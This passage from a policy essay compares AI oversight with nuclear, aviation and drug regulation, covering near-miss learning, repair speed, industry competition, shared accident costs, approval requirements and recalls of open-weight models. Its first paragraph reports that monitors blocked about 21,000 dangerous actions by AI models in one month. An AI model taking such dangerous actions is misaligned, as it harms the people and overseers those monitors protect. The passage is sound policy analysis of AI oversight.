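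Nuclear power is a closer comparison for that danger, because its regulators and operators also study events that could have led to a disaster but didn't. AI developers could do the same with the dangerous actions their monitors block. Anthropic counted about 21,000 of these in one month. But such warnings can fail to reach the people who need them. The Lion Air crew that flew the day before the crash survived the fault, but the next crew never learned how.

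Lessons also last longer when designs change slowly. The MAX stayed grounded in the United States for about 20 months while Boeing changed its software. If an aircraft flies for 25 years, a 20-month repair still protects passengers for 93 per cent of that time. An AI model may have a successor within six months, so a repair that slow would come too late. However, a developer can change a model on its own servers overnight, and a technique that fixes one model may work on the next. Rapid change is therefore less of a problem for faults that successive models share than for new faults that come with new abilities.

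Competition would be a bigger obstacle to mutual inspection among AI developers than it was among nuclear owners. In 1979 American electric utilities were largely local monopolies, so a visiting engineer from another company could do little commercial harm with what he learned. Regulators also set the utilities' prices to cover their costs. The NRC still exempts such utilities from one financial check because customers' bills provide the money for safe operation. AI developers compete for the same customers, keep their methods secret and can't count on passing on the cost of safety. Sharing accident costs in a small pool would give them stronger incentives, though. If six developers split the cost of any accident equally, each would pay about 17 per cent of the damage, compared with about 1 per cent for the owner of one reactor among 94.

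Aircraft, reactors and drugs all need a regulator's approval before use, while none of the AI laws described earlier makes a developer wait for permission to release a model. This makes user fees harder to introduce for AI. Drug companies pay for reviewers because they can't sell a drug until it has been reviewed, but an AI company can already sell an unreviewed model, so more reviewers would only add to its costs. If a law required approval, AI developers would have the same reason as drug companies to fund a larger regulator, and probably to demand review deadlines.

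The power to refuse approval also does little if the regulator lacks people who understand the product. The FAA had that power and still approved the MAX. It could also take unsafe aircraft out of service, and was able to do so after the crashes because every MAX had a known owner. A regulator could do much the same with a model that runs on a developer's servers, but not with an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.
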